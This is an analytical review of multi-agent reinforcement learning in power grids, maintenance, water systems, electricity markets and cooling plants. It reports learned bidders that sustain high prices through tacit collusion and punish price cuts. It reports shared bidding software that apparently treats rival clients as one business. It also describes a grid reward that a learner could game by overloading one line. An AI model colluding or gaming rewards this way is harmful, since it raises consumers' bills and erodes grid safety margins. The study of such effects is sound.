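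### Would RAND's grid recover if the runs were longer?

RAND released the study as a working paper, without formal editing or peer review, and its text is inconsistent about the number of adopters. The description of the method lists one, three, six, ten and twelve adopters of each type, but the discussion of the results describes the graph for three of each as the graph for six of each, perhaps because three generators and three aggregators make six. The drift therefore starts somewhere between three and ten adopters of each type, and the paper doesn't support a more exact threshold. It also doesn't report how many runs drifted.

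A bigger difficulty is that the poor state doesn't depend on a mixture of AI and human operators. Tapia and colleagues first tried to reproduce an earlier model by Wang and colleagues, in which every operator can choose any action, and they couldn't match its results completely. Their version, in effect a grid in which everyone has adopted AI, already had the poor state near −4.5 million. This result supports their explanation, since the drift appears where everyone has a wide choice and sometimes errs. But it also means that people with the same freedom and error rate would produce the same drift without AI.

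It is also doubtful that the poor state is an equilibrium. Tapia and colleagues suggest that it may be the Nash equilibrium of the game, which would make its distance from the best score the price of anarchy. But in a potential game, the joint action with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, because an operator could gain by deviating only if the potential rose further. The poor state is therefore at most a second, worse equilibrium. The potential is also the score that a planner would maximise, so these operators have no conflict of interest and their problem would be miscoordination.

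Tapia and colleagues infer that the state is stable from the fact that runs stay in it. They don't report a deviation test, which would check whether a different action would have left each operator better off. Such a test could well find a better action. If demand exceeds supply in this model, any generator with output to spare gains by producing more. An imbalance can therefore last only if every operator able to reduce it has reached a limit, or if new errors keep undoing the corrections.

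The theory of the SoftMax rule gives some evidence about which of these it is. If every operator can choose among all its actions on each of its turns, as in the baseline, the group's long-run share of time in each joint action is proportional to e^(β × potential), where β is again the strength of the preference for better payoffs. The group therefore spends at least as much time in the best joint action as in any other. A run that has fallen to −4.5 million should eventually recover, unless there are so many poor joint actions that together they take up most of the group's time.

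If β were 0.00001 (an invented value), the group would spend about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much time on a joint action scoring −15,000 as on one scoring −4.5 million. But 24 operators with 100 actions each have 10⁴⁸ joint actions, so the poor ones might outnumber the good ones by more than 3 × 10¹⁹ to one. If they do, the group will spend most of its time on poor ones, however long it runs.

So the poor state could be a trap that the operators would have escaped in longer runs. A grid with twelve AI operators of each type has at least 24 operators, and only one acts in each step, so each gets at most about 42 turns per run on average. If a step represented five minutes, a run would cover three and a half days. If a step represented one day's bidding, a run would cover nearly three years, and a utility could hardly ignore a trap that lasted longer than that.

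The poor state could also be the level at which random errors and corrections balance. The score returned to about −4.5 million after disturbances in either direction, which fits this explanation, though a trap would behave similarly. If errors and corrections are balancing, waiting wouldn't help but reducing errors would, and controllers that stop exploring after training might never drift. Starting new runs in the poor state and gradually reducing the errors would help distinguish this balance from a trap. Tapia and colleagues report a test with fewer errors and no drift, but it's unclear from the paper whether those operators had the full range of actions. They call for longer runs.

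The poor state might not go unnoticed either. The paper gives only the total score, but the penalty for imbalance is large by design and probably accounts for most of the 4.5 million. On a real grid, a large imbalance would pull the frequency away from its nominal value within seconds, and relays would start to disconnect customers or generators. The model has no relays. It also has no lines that can overload, so it can't show whether a grid with a good score has lost operating margin.

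Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or limiting AI to positions where its mistakes can't do disproportionate harm. Their results bear more directly on a less ambitious precaution, a cap on how far any one operator can move in a single step. Their test of such a cap shows that a tight one can have significant drawbacks.

### Spare components make coordination harder

The maintenance study compared trained controllers with a solution close to optimal. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) simulated a system of four components, each with its own controller. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and it deteriorates at random until its controller repairs it. In each period, a controller can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. An inspection costs 3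 to 8 units and a repair costs 30 to 90, with a fixed charge of 4 for mobilising a crew. The total cost also includes 750 units times the probability that the whole system fails. All four controllers are trained to minimise this same total.

Bhustali and colleagues then varied the redundancy. In one version the system runs only if all four components work. In the others it needs three, two or one.

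Each of the four components has three possible conditions, so the system has 81 joint states, and the controllers have 81 joint actions. A planning program called SARSOP can handle a problem of that size, and it serves as a central benchmark that chooses for all four components at once using information from every controller. The researchers also tuned a conventional rule that inspects at fixed intervals, starting with the components most likely to have failed, and repairs whatever shows enough damage. They trained nine kinds of learner, ten times each. In two of them, a single program picks all four actions. In the other seven, whose average is shown in the table, the controllers choose separately.

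| Components that must work | Near-optimal cost | Extra cost of the tuned rule | Extra cost of the separate learners | The same, in cost units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | 22% | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 18% | 2.2% | 6.6 |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 15% | 5.6% | 7.8 |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 39% | 10.3% | 5.2 |

The percentage gap grows with each increase in redundancy. This held when Bhustali and colleagues removed the mobilisation charge, halved the penalty for failure, or used only two or three components. But the last column, calculated from the costs they report for each method, rises and then falls. Part of the percentage's growth comes from a shrinking denominator, because a system with three spares costs so little to maintain. The result is not an argument against spares, since that system is still by far the cheapest to run.

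Redundancy makes coordination harder because it makes the value of each repair depend on what the other controllers do. A failed component always needs repair if every component must work, but if one working component is enough, the repair may be essential or completely unnecessary. Suppose two pumps have failed, repairs cost 1 and 2, and a system failure costs 20. The best plan is to repair both pumps for 3 if the system needs both, or only the one that is cheaper to repair, for 1, if the system needs just one.

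Now suppose the two controllers learn additive scores, the method that failed in the climbing game. In the best additive fit, repair scores 9 higher than not repairing for the cheaper pump and 8 higher for the other, whether the system needs one pump or both. Both controllers therefore always repair, and when one pump is enough, the group spends 3 instead of 1. Bhustali and colleagues prove this in general and extend the result to QMIX, a more flexible method in which a higher score for one controller can never lower the joint score. In the four-component system that needs only one working component, the additive method had the largest gap of the seven methods, at about 15%.

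With that much redundancy, the SARSOP policy maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the other two fail. Many of the learners found the same basic plan. In the best of them, the two active controllers each settled into a repair every five periods, with one cycle starting three periods after the other, although neither controller could observe the time or the other's component. That policy still cost 6.3% more than the near-optimum.

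The excess took different forms. Some learners repaired or mobilised crews too often, some mistimed their inspections, and some ran a higher risk of failure. A maintenance manager would see nothing odd in most of this. In the most redundant system, the separate learners cut costs by about 21% on average compared with the tuned rule. A utility that compared them only with that rule would call this a success and never learn about the remaining 10%.

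The true gap may be larger. For the most redundant system, SARSOP bounds the optimum between about 43.7 and 51.8, and the percentages compare the learners with a policy that costs 50.4. If the optimum were at the bottom of that range, the average gap would be 27%. The comparison also favors the learners because it uses the best point in the best of ten training runs for each method. A utility that trains its controllers once would probably do worse.

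Some of the gap might be unavoidable for controllers that have information only about their own components, since SARSOP has information about the whole system. But one of the seven methods also gave every controller the full information and still ended 6.8% above the near-optimum. The two methods that chose all the actions together came within 1% in their best runs. The main obstacle in this system therefore seems to be that the controllers choose their actions separately, although even a central learner sometimes got stuck, in one run maintaining only one component when it should have maintained two.

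### Four valves on one treatment plant

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) studies controllers with partly different goals in a simulated water treatment plant. The plant has four outlet valves, each supplying a different sector such as farming or industry. A separate controller opens or closes each valve, and its reward is the water it delivers plus a tenth of what its neighbours deliver. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water. At each step it gains a fixed amount and loses 0.025 units through each open valve. The simulation ends if the plant runs dry.

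In the main test, the plant gained 0.055 units per step for up to 100 steps. Four valves that never close together draw 0.1 units per step, so they empty the plant after about 11 steps and deliver little more than 1 unit in total. Four valves that took turns could deliver nearly 6 units. When the valves never close, the failure is easy to notice because the taps run dry. Failures are harder to notice between these two extremes, where some controllers hold back and others take advantage of it.

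To find them, Pretorius and colleagues trained seven kinds of learner under conditions ranging from plenty to scarcity. They classed a resulting policy as greedy if it kept its valve shut less than 25% of the time, and as restrained if it did so more than 35% of the time. They then combined greedy and restrained policies in every proportion and recorded the reward each received, to see which mixtures were equilibria.

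Most of the systems had an inefficient or unequal equilibrium. Fully independent learners had two equilibria. In one, two controllers were restrained and two were greedy, taking as much water as they wanted. In the other, all four were restrained, and the total was the highest of any mixture of greedy and restrained controllers. Neither equilibrium was secure, because a small disturbance could move the group away from it and the group might not return. DIAL and CommNet, two methods that let controllers exchange messages, reached an equilibrium with the highest total of any mixture, but the greedy controllers got more water than the restrained ones. Only NeurComm, another method with messages, completely removed the incentive to be greedy.

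Pretorius and colleagues concluded that a system that seems to work can settle at an inefficient or unequal equilibrium, and that such outcomes "do not provide a clear signal for system failure". Few others had said this so directly about infrastructure in 2020.

The study is weak evidence about real waterworks. The model has no pipes, pressure or pumps, and the learning methods are old. The test for equilibrium allowed each controller only two kinds of behaviour, so some of the equilibria might not have held if a third had been allowed. The best total was only the best among the mixtures tested, although the model is small enough that the optimum could have been calculated directly.

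### Keeping a grid running

Two recent studies used Grid2Op, a far more detailed simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. It calculates the flow on every line, disconnects lines that stay overloaded, and ends a run when the grid can no longer supply its customers. Both studies scored learners mainly by survival, the share of the planned period that the grid kept running.

*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) is a standard set of tests in which several learners each control a region of a power grid and share one reward. The grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations, and the learners act every five minutes in simulations that cover a week to a month. In one type of test, they switch lines on or off and regroup the connections inside substations. In the other, they adjust generators, renewable output and batteries.

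On the 14-substation grid, a run lasts up to 28 days. With no intervention, the grid survives for an average of 18% of that time, or about five days. Separate controllers trained with a method called MAPPO kept it running for 79% of the time, about 22 days, by reconfiguring it. A single learner in charge of the whole grid reached 38%, and another multi-agent method, QPLEX, reached 4%, which is worse than doing nothing. On the 118-substation grid, even MAPPO failed at reconfiguration. In the easier task of adjusting that grid's generators and batteries, MAPPO kept the grid running for 58% of a week and the single learner for 67%, but the single learner needed about three times as much training.

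A central learner therefore can't replace a central benchmark. On the small grid, the learner that saw everything survived less than half as long as the separate ones. Compared with it, the separate controllers would appear to have no gap, but only because it performed poorly. Marchesini and colleagues didn't compute an optimum for either task, so their results rank the methods without showing how far the best one falls short of the optimum.

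They attribute the learners' difficulty on large grids partly to a problem familiar from the theory. Actions that relieved the lines in one region often overloaded distant lines in another. The reward is shared, so no learner gained from this, but each found it hard to connect a distant, delayed overload with its own earlier action.

Marchesini and colleagues' reward for adjusting generators also shows how a learner could reduce the safety margin without breaking a rule. The reward equals 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines. If ten lines all carried 50% of their rating, the reward would be 0.5. If nine of them carried 40% and the tenth carried 98%, the average loading would fall to 45.8% and the reward would rise to 0.542. Training would therefore favor the second pattern, even though almost any disturbance would overload the tenth line. The learner would lose reward later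 if that line tripped and the grid failed, but that might not happen in a mild week. They don't report that their learners did this. Anyone who adopts such a reward should check the most heavily loaded line as well as the average.

de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, tested a direct remedy for controllers that get in one another's way. Some of them work for the grid operator TenneT. In their design, a separate program for each region proposes a change, and a coordinator that sees the whole grid carries out just one of the proposals. The programs step in only when some line reaches 95% of its limit.

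The hardest test was a 14-substation grid that also loses lines at random. With no control actions, the grid survived for 4.3% of the possible time. A rule-based program that tries every action in the simulator and picks the best for the next five minutes raised this to 7.7%. A single learner did worse than the rule-based program, and learned regional programs with a learned coordinator did better than either. The best results came from a learned coordinator that chose among proposals from regional versions of the rule-based program.

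Learned regional programs under a coordinator with a fixed rule did worse than a single learner on two of the three easier tests, so de Mol and colleagues left this design out of the hardest test. They conclude that the coordinator has to plan several moves ahead. In their best design, the regional programs looked only one step ahead, and the coordinator made up for it.

That best design was also erratic. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting values, one group improved steeply and another stayed at a much lower level. The published average for the hardest test covers only the good group, and just two of the ten runs finished training, because the method needs so much computing. Only the coordinator was learning in this design, so the split can't be two equilibria in which learners trapped one another. A single learner can also get stuck, so anyone who finds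 a poor pattern in a group of learners has to rule that out before blaming their interaction.

These results are good evidence that coordination can help, at least on small grids. They don't show how much further performance could improve, since de Mol and colleagues also had no computed optimum to compare against. The remedy also needs someone who can see the whole grid and has authority over every region. A transmission operator has both, but nobody has both for the batteries and chargers of a few thousand households.

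### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op is the most realistic simulator in this group, but Marchesini and colleagues note that it leaves out disturbances that last less than a few seconds, the details of inverters and protection equipment, and some limits on what operators may do. Without detailed protection equipment, a simulated grid may keep running in a state that real relays would have interrupted. Their tests also don't explicitly require that the grid could survive the loss of any single component, so a grid can score well with no margin in reserve.

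Survival is a poor measure of failure without a fault because it counts only blackouts, which are hardly failures of that kind. Two groups of controllers that both avoid a blackout for a month get the same score, even if one wastes more energy or wears out its switches twice as fast. The try-everything program in the study by de Mol and colleagues survived for 96% of the time on the 14-substation grid without random outages. When scores are this close to the maximum, it is hard to tell from survival which of two controllers runs the grid better.

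The simulations also cover miscoordination much more than conflict. In the maintenance study and both grid studies, all the controllers share one reward. In RAND's model the payoffs differ, but the potential ties them to a common score. Only the water model has controllers with conflicting goals, and it is the crudest of the five. Real networks contain plenty of conflict because the owners of batteries, buildings and power stations pay separate bills.

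None of the five models includes the people who would normally notice a problem and step in. An engineer can change a strange repair schedule, and a utility can retrain its controllers every year, so lasting inefficiency might be rarer in practice than in simulation. But this depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the maintenance results suggest that an engineer would be reassured by the most likely check, a comparison with the old rule.

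Size is the hardest limit to get around. SARSOP could compute a near-optimal plan for at most four components. Ten components of the same kind would have 59,049 joint states and as many joint actions, and a real network has thousands of components. Bhustali and colleagues do not establish how large the gap is in bigger systems. A utility can measure the gap this exactly only on systems small enough for a single program to control everything.

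## Automated bidding in electricity markets: simulations and market records

In most of the simulations of grids and repair crews, every controller had the same goal. Companies that sell electricity, by contrast, compete, and some already leave most of their bidding to software. Wholesale markets also record offers and prices in detail, so researchers can look for poor joint behaviour in real markets as well as in simulations.

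### How one offer sets everybody's price

In a typical power auction, sellers offer quantities of electricity at prices they choose. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price that every accepted seller receives. Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which serves the country's east and south, runs such an auction in each region every five minutes. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, explains that a seller in the NEM spreads its capacity over up to ten price bands. The seller must fix the bands' prices the day before, but it can move capacity between bands until the auction, a practice called rebidding.

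Suppose demand is 100 MW for one hour. A wind farm offers 50 MW at $10 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a gas plant offers 50 MW at its cost of $120, and a company can produce 60 MW at a cost of $30. If the company offers everything at cost, the operator buys all the wind power and 50 MW from the company. The price is $30, so the company only covers its cost. If it offers just 40 MW, the operator has to buy 10 MW from the gas plant, and the price rises to $120. The company sells less but earns $3,600 above its cost. It could earn $4,450 by offering all 60 MW at $119, of which it would sell 50 MW.

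A learned bidder rewarded for profit can find either strategy by trial and error, without a partner or an instruction to raise prices.

When the company holds back 20 MW, buyers pay $9,000 more, but the cost of producing the electricity rises by only $900. The other $8,100 moves from buyers to the company and the wind farm. When the company offers at $119, buyers pay $8,900 more and the cost of production doesn't change. A central benchmark that counts only production costs would therefore show no efficiency gap in this second case, although the buyers' bill has nearly quadrupled.

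### High prices without an agreement

The company in this example has market power, and its high offer is an ordinary equilibrium. Tacit collusion differs because sellers keep the price above the level any of them would choose if only the current auction mattered.

In a simplified example, two power stations can each meet the full demand of 100 MW at a cost of $20 per MWh. They can offer only $60 or $90, and they split the sales if their offers match. If both offer $90, each earns $3,500 an hour. If both offer $60, each earns $2,000. If only one offers $60, it makes all the sales and earns $4,000, and the other earns nothing. In a single auction, $60 is the better choice whatever the other station does, so both choose it.

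Repeated auctions can change this. Suppose each station offers at $90 until the other undercuts it, then switches permanently to $60. Undercutting gains a station $500 once but loses it $1,500 in every later auction. This is unprofitable if the station values a dollar of profit in the next auction at more than 25 cents now. Learned bidders usually give the next auction far more weight than that. If they can also remember past prices, that is enough to sustain the $90 offers without exchanging a message.

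Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, concluded that Australian law did not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the National Electricity Market (NEM). Chan proposed several remedies, including a wider legal definition of a "concerted practice" and less transparency about bids.

### Why simulations disagree about collusion

In 2007 Athina Tellidou and Anastasios Bakirtzis reported tacit collusion in a simulated electricity market whose generators used Q-learning. Basic Q-learning keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation. Emilio Calvano and colleagues renewed interest in the subject in 2020 with a study of Q-learning sellers in a general price competition. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the others punished the cut, and prices then gradually recovered.

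Newer methods use neural networks instead of a table, and can behave differently. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three methods in simulated price competition. Table-based Q-learning tended to set prices furthest above the competitive level. DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, came closer to that level, and PPO, which adjusts the bidding rule directly in small steps, came closest.

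The way each method stores its experience may explain part of this. A table entry changes only when the seller tries that price in that situation. If a price cut did badly early in training, its low estimate can remain long after the rivals have changed their behaviour. When a neural network updates its estimate for one price, it also adjusts its estimates for similar prices and situations, so outdated estimates are less likely to last.

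Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, in *By Fair Means or Foul*, came to the opposite conclusion about DQN and PPO. They ran 90 simulations in which three or five sellers set prices for a general retail product. They put the competitive price at 1.01 and the monopoly price at 1.50, but the sellers' prices ended up above 1.50 on average. Hiding rivals' prices from the sellers made little difference.

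Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark. In one of the paper's settings, buyers favour cheaper sellers but don't always choose the cheapest, so a seller can raise its price and keep many of its customers without colluding. With three sellers and a unit cost of 1, the paper's formulas for sales and profit give a single-round equilibrium price of 1.60, above even its monopoly price. A price above the 1.01 benchmark therefore doesn't show whether sellers are colluding in this setting. The benchmark is sound where every buyer takes the cheapest offer, and the high prices there are better evidence of collusion.

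### Testing for punishment

A better test is to look for the threat that sustains tacit collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators with learned bidding on a seven-node network. The generators had a combined capacity of 157 MW, and demand was between 66 and 96 MW. Each learner chose a single number that set how steeply its offers rose above its true cost, and it trained over 100,000 auctions. The study covered 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, cost differences and whether transmission lines could reach capacity. Prices rose much further above the competitive level when lines could reach capacity, especially with high demand and similar costs.

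Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then examined three of the more suspicious versions by forcing one generator, after training, to take the highest profit it could get in each auction. In both low-demand versions, other generators cut their offers, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later returned to their old offers. In the medium-demand version, the others didn't respond this way and the generator kept its gain. They attribute the high price there to market power created by the network's limits, and point out that price levels alone could not have distinguished this version from the other two.

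The researchers then retrained the learners with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. The punishments disappeared, as the theory predicts, but the sellers often charged about as much as before. This weakens the case that collusion was the main cause of the high prices. Transmission lines filled to capacity probably explain a good part of the price, even in the two versions that showed signs of collusion.

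The learners were also less independent than rival companies would be, because part of the training algorithm could use information from the whole market. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou say their results are an alarm bell but aren't conclusive.

### Competitive results by design

*Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) cites other, earlier simulations in which putting more weight on future profits increased the generators' profits and moved them away from the calculated equilibrium.

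Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues model investment in a simplified version of the Italian electricity system. Each company is a separately trained PPO learner that decides which power stations to build. Separate training is unreliable, so they searched extensively over the training settings to make sure the results were consistent with competition.

This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing market designs. But it means the competitive outcome is partly a product of the search, so it can't show that learned bidders compete when left to themselves. A company tuning its own bidding software would presumably look for the most profitable settings, which could produce quite different behaviour.

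### False equilibria

Bidders in a simulation can also settle on a pattern that isn't an equilibrium. *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig et al., 2024) tracks two numbers to detect this. The prediction error is the difference between the profit a learner predicts and the profit it receives. The optimality deficit is the extra profit a learner could earn by changing its offer while the others keep theirs, which is zero for every learner at an equilibrium. Measuring this deficit therefore amounts to a unilateral deviation test.

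In the simplest experiment, three generators each had 50 MW of capacity. Each could offer half, three quarters or all of it, at one of ten prices between half its cost and ten times its cost. After 100,000 auctions, the generators could still have earned more profit, even though the prediction error was near zero, which would normally suggest that training had worked. A single generator with no rivals earned almost the maximum profit, so the learning method itself could find the best offer.

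As in the climbing game, each learner estimates the value of an offer from its average profit against whatever its rivals offered at the time. It can predict its profit accurately for the offers everyone has settled on and still be wrong about an offer it has stopped trying.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues then compared two methods that use neural networks. DDPG trains each bidder separately, while MADDPG uses the other bidders' offers to estimate each bidder's profit during training. When two sellers competed on price alone, MADDPG left a much smaller deficit. When sellers chose both price and quantity, those trained with DDPG earned more. A market designer who saw only the DDPG result would overestimate how much strategic bidding the market allows, and might redesign the market to fix a problem caused by the training method. However, the researchers didn't compute the deficit when sellers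 chose both price and quantity, so their explanation relies partly on the price-only market.

They also prove that a learner that is given everyone's offers will learn to estimate its own profit correctly for every combination of offers, provided training keeps including the combinations where its estimate is still wrong. They conclude that such training is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but this doesn't follow for every game, because learners can still cycle as they did in rock-paper-scissors.

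A false equilibrium might also make a market look more competitive than it is. Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets*, used German and Austrian data to simulate a market for the reserves that keep the grid in balance. Learned bidding led to lower costs for the market operator than two exact methods of finding an equilibrium, but it divided profits less consistently among the sellers. The lower costs could reflect stronger competition, or the learners may have missed profitable offers. A deviation test could help distinguish between these explanations.

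### Petrol stations in Germany

The clearest field evidence that pricing algorithms can raise margins comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices.

After adoption, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. The study's 2020 working paper reported an average increase of about 9%. The increase took time to appear, and according to Schlechtinger and colleagues, the researchers inferred that the algorithms had gradually learned to collude tacitly.

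The comparison with stations that had no competitors makes this more convincing, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. Still, the evidence for learning comes from prices, not from observing the software itself. The 9% also can't be applied to electricity, because petrol stations have no transmission lines and no auction that sets one price for everybody.

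### What Australians say about battery bidding

Large batteries have made automated bidding a public issue in Australia. The WattClarity article *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets* reports that batteries in the NEM trade almost entirely through software with human oversight, and that they set the price up to 20% of the time in the evening peaks.

In July 2024, staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, wrote a working paper titled *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. It became public only in September 2025 (McArdle, 2025, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*). The staff described pricing algorithms as already pervasive and expected them to use more machine learning. They also listed benefits, including faster and cheaper decisions and easier entry for new generators. RenewEconomy's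 *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that the staff didn't know how anyone would detect algorithmic collusion and expected any method to be extremely expensive.

A government-commissioned review of the market then recommended, in draft, that authorities respond to the risks of "excessive rebidding and algorithmic bidding". Tesla (2026), which sells the bidding program Autobidder, argued against restrictions. A battery's charge can change unexpectedly while it helps steady the grid's frequency, so its offers need constant updating. Tesla wrote that owners set the strategy and the limits, and that the software cannot "coordinate with others without explicit human input". But it accepted a "trust but verify" approach and said that outside checks of the algorithms' independence could increase confidence.

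Fluence, the other large supplier, said that its Mosaic system works fundamentally differently from the algorithms in the AEMC paper. It considered the existing rules sufficient and said that its customers, who include battery owners, vet bidding software carefully before choosing it. When the energy regulator proposed a code to mark algorithmic rebids, Fluence objected in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that most battery rebids combine human intentions with automatic execution. It predicted that many companies would simply put the code on every rebid.

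In its *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* (2026), the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocacy group, asked the regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion. It argued that nobody can currently tell a legitimate rebid from one made merely to increase profit.

Tesla's best argument is that batteries compete with gas plants to set the evening price, and more companies control the batteries than the gas plants. Of 16 projects that won contracts in a recent government tender, only two went to traditional companies that both generate and retail electricity. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* likewise credits batteries with reducing concentration in the wholesale market. However, the number of owners is a good measure of competition only if each owner's software pursues that owner's profit alone.

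### Why high prices don't prove collusion

On a hot evening with little wind, the operator may need the most expensive plants, and the price would be high even if everyone offered at cost. A battery's cost is also hard for an outsider to estimate, because electricity sold at six o'clock can't be sold again at seven. If the battery's owner expects a price of $300 at seven, an offer of $300 at six may be competitive.

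Similar bids are also weak evidence of coordination, because batteries that use the same forecast will tend to raise their offers together even if each seeks only its own owner's profit. In July 2025 the NEM began to publish the total energy stored in each region's batteries, updated every five minutes. Eschenbaum found that bids from batteries with the same software supplier moved together more closely after this change. They also responded better to scarcity, which helps the market use stored energy when it is most valuable. Chan proposed less transparency, which might make the bids less similar but also less responsive to scarcity.

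Eschenbaum therefore tested whose profits the bids served. He linked 42 batteries to 11 suppliers of bidding software, and found that Tesla and Fluence supplied the software for two thirds of the capacity whose supplier was known. Using data from April 2025 to February 2026, he estimated the value of each battery's stored energy. He then took capacity that a battery had offered above the market price, lowered the offer to the market price and reran the auction in a simulation.

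Suppose this change would have earned the battery's owner an extra $40 but cost other owners who use the same software $50 by lowering the market price. An owner concerned only with its own profit should have made the change. Leaving the capacity unsold makes sense only if each dollar of the others' profit counts for at least 80 cents of the owner's.

The weight that best fitted the actual bids was close to 1, as if the software treated all its clients' batteries as one business. The test found this effect when one supplier ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. It found no such effect below 30%, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test. Eschenbaum repeated the calculation with 500 comparison groups of batteries from different suppliers, and none fitted the bids as well as the real groups. The effect was strongest in rebids made within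 fifteen minutes of the auction, when forecasts are accurate, so hindsight is an unlikely explanation.

Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a market of this size. The estimate holds all other bids fixed, although other sellers would probably respond to a change. If the finding is right, a competition authority that looked only at ownership would miss the problem.

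This evidence comes from a recent working paper by one economist, Eschenbaum, and the test is indirect. He argues that hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the result, but a forecast error shared by one supplier's clients is harder to exclude. The test also can't show why the software behaves this way. A program could bid in its clients' joint interest because of its design, without having learned to collude, so the result is stronger evidence about shared software than about learned bidders.

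New batteries may already be making the market more competitive. In a guest article on WattClarity, Franz David Schaefer compared the winters of 2025 and 2026. He found that batteries had moved capacity from very high prices into the competitive range, while revenue at the established batteries fell from $85.4 million to $13.2 million. A milder winter could account for some of that. Eschenbaum's data end before the winter of 2026, so repeating his test on that season would show whether batteries with the same software still held back for one another once they faced more competition.

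## Learned controllers in service: what field trials measured

Reports on learned controllers running real equipment usually give one main figure, the improvement over the previous method of control. Some of the best-documented cases are cooling plants and a motorway in Tennessee, where 67 learned controllers have set speed limits since 2024.

### Cooling a campus and a shopping centre

Large buildings often use a chiller plant for cooling. Chillers cool water, pumps send it around the building, and cooling towers release the heat outside. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at two such plants, each with a single learned controller. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind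 and the equipment company Trane.

Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including target values such as water temperature and on/off switches for machines. It generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and neural networks trained on the plant's own records predicted the results of each. The controller discarded any combination likely to break a limit, then usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it tried one whose predicted results were less certain, to learn from it.

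The team worked with Trane and the building managers to write 59 limits on the settings, which the controller could never break. Another 24 limits applied to results, such as temperatures, and the controller could break those if its predictions were wrong. The building's existing control system also checked every action and could change it or return the plant to Trane's conventional rules. Stewart and colleagues suggest similar fallbacks for high-consequence uses of AI on power grids.

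Luo and colleagues measured the energy saving by alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules for three months. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It stayed within the limits on results about as often as Trane's rules did. Engineers had tuned those rules before the trial, so the saving might be larger at an average plant.

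Alternating the two control methods by day gives each a similar share of clean and dirty equipment, which makes the test much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. If somebody had cleaned the chillers just before the new controller took over, the gain from cleaning would have looked like an effect of the controller in a before-and-after comparison.

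Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which supplied the chillers with colder water and saved more energy in the chillers than it added in the towers. If the towers use 5 more units of energy and the chillers use 12 fewer, a single controller running both saves 7 units. A separate tower controller rewarded only for reducing the towers' own energy use would not run them harder, because that would add 5 units.

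The reward covered only the plant's energy use, so it left out the energy used by the fans that blow air through the buildings. Slightly warmer water would save energy at the chillers but could make those fans use more. The 9% and 13% savings are for the plant alone, and the saving for the whole building could be smaller.

As the maintenance study showed, a saving over the old rules doesn't show how close a controller came to the joint optimum. Luo and colleagues couldn't calculate that optimum without an accurate model of the plant, which they didn't have. They had chosen reinforcement learning partly because it doesn't require such a model.

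### Data centres

Google had already used learned control to cool its data centres, with an algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe as similar to theirs. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, reports another Google project, which regulated temperature and airflow in a large data centre. They call it an application of reinforcement learning, although the title names a different method, in which a program predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the best predicted results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that settles the matter. It describes the chiller trials as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

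Meta has used reinforcement learning to control the airflow into its data centres since 2021. According to Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), this cut the energy used by supply fans in one pilot region by 20% on average, and water use by 4%. The 20% applies only to those fans, so the percentage energy saving for the whole site is smaller. Meta trains the controller in a simulator because a miscalculation during an experiment on a live data centre could cause a loss of power (Meta, 2022).

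Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a controller on historical records, without a simulator, and let it run air-cooling units in a large working data centre. They report that in 2,000 hours of experiments it saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit. Cooling typically takes 30% to 40% of a data centre's energy, so the saving would be roughly 4% to 8% of the total.
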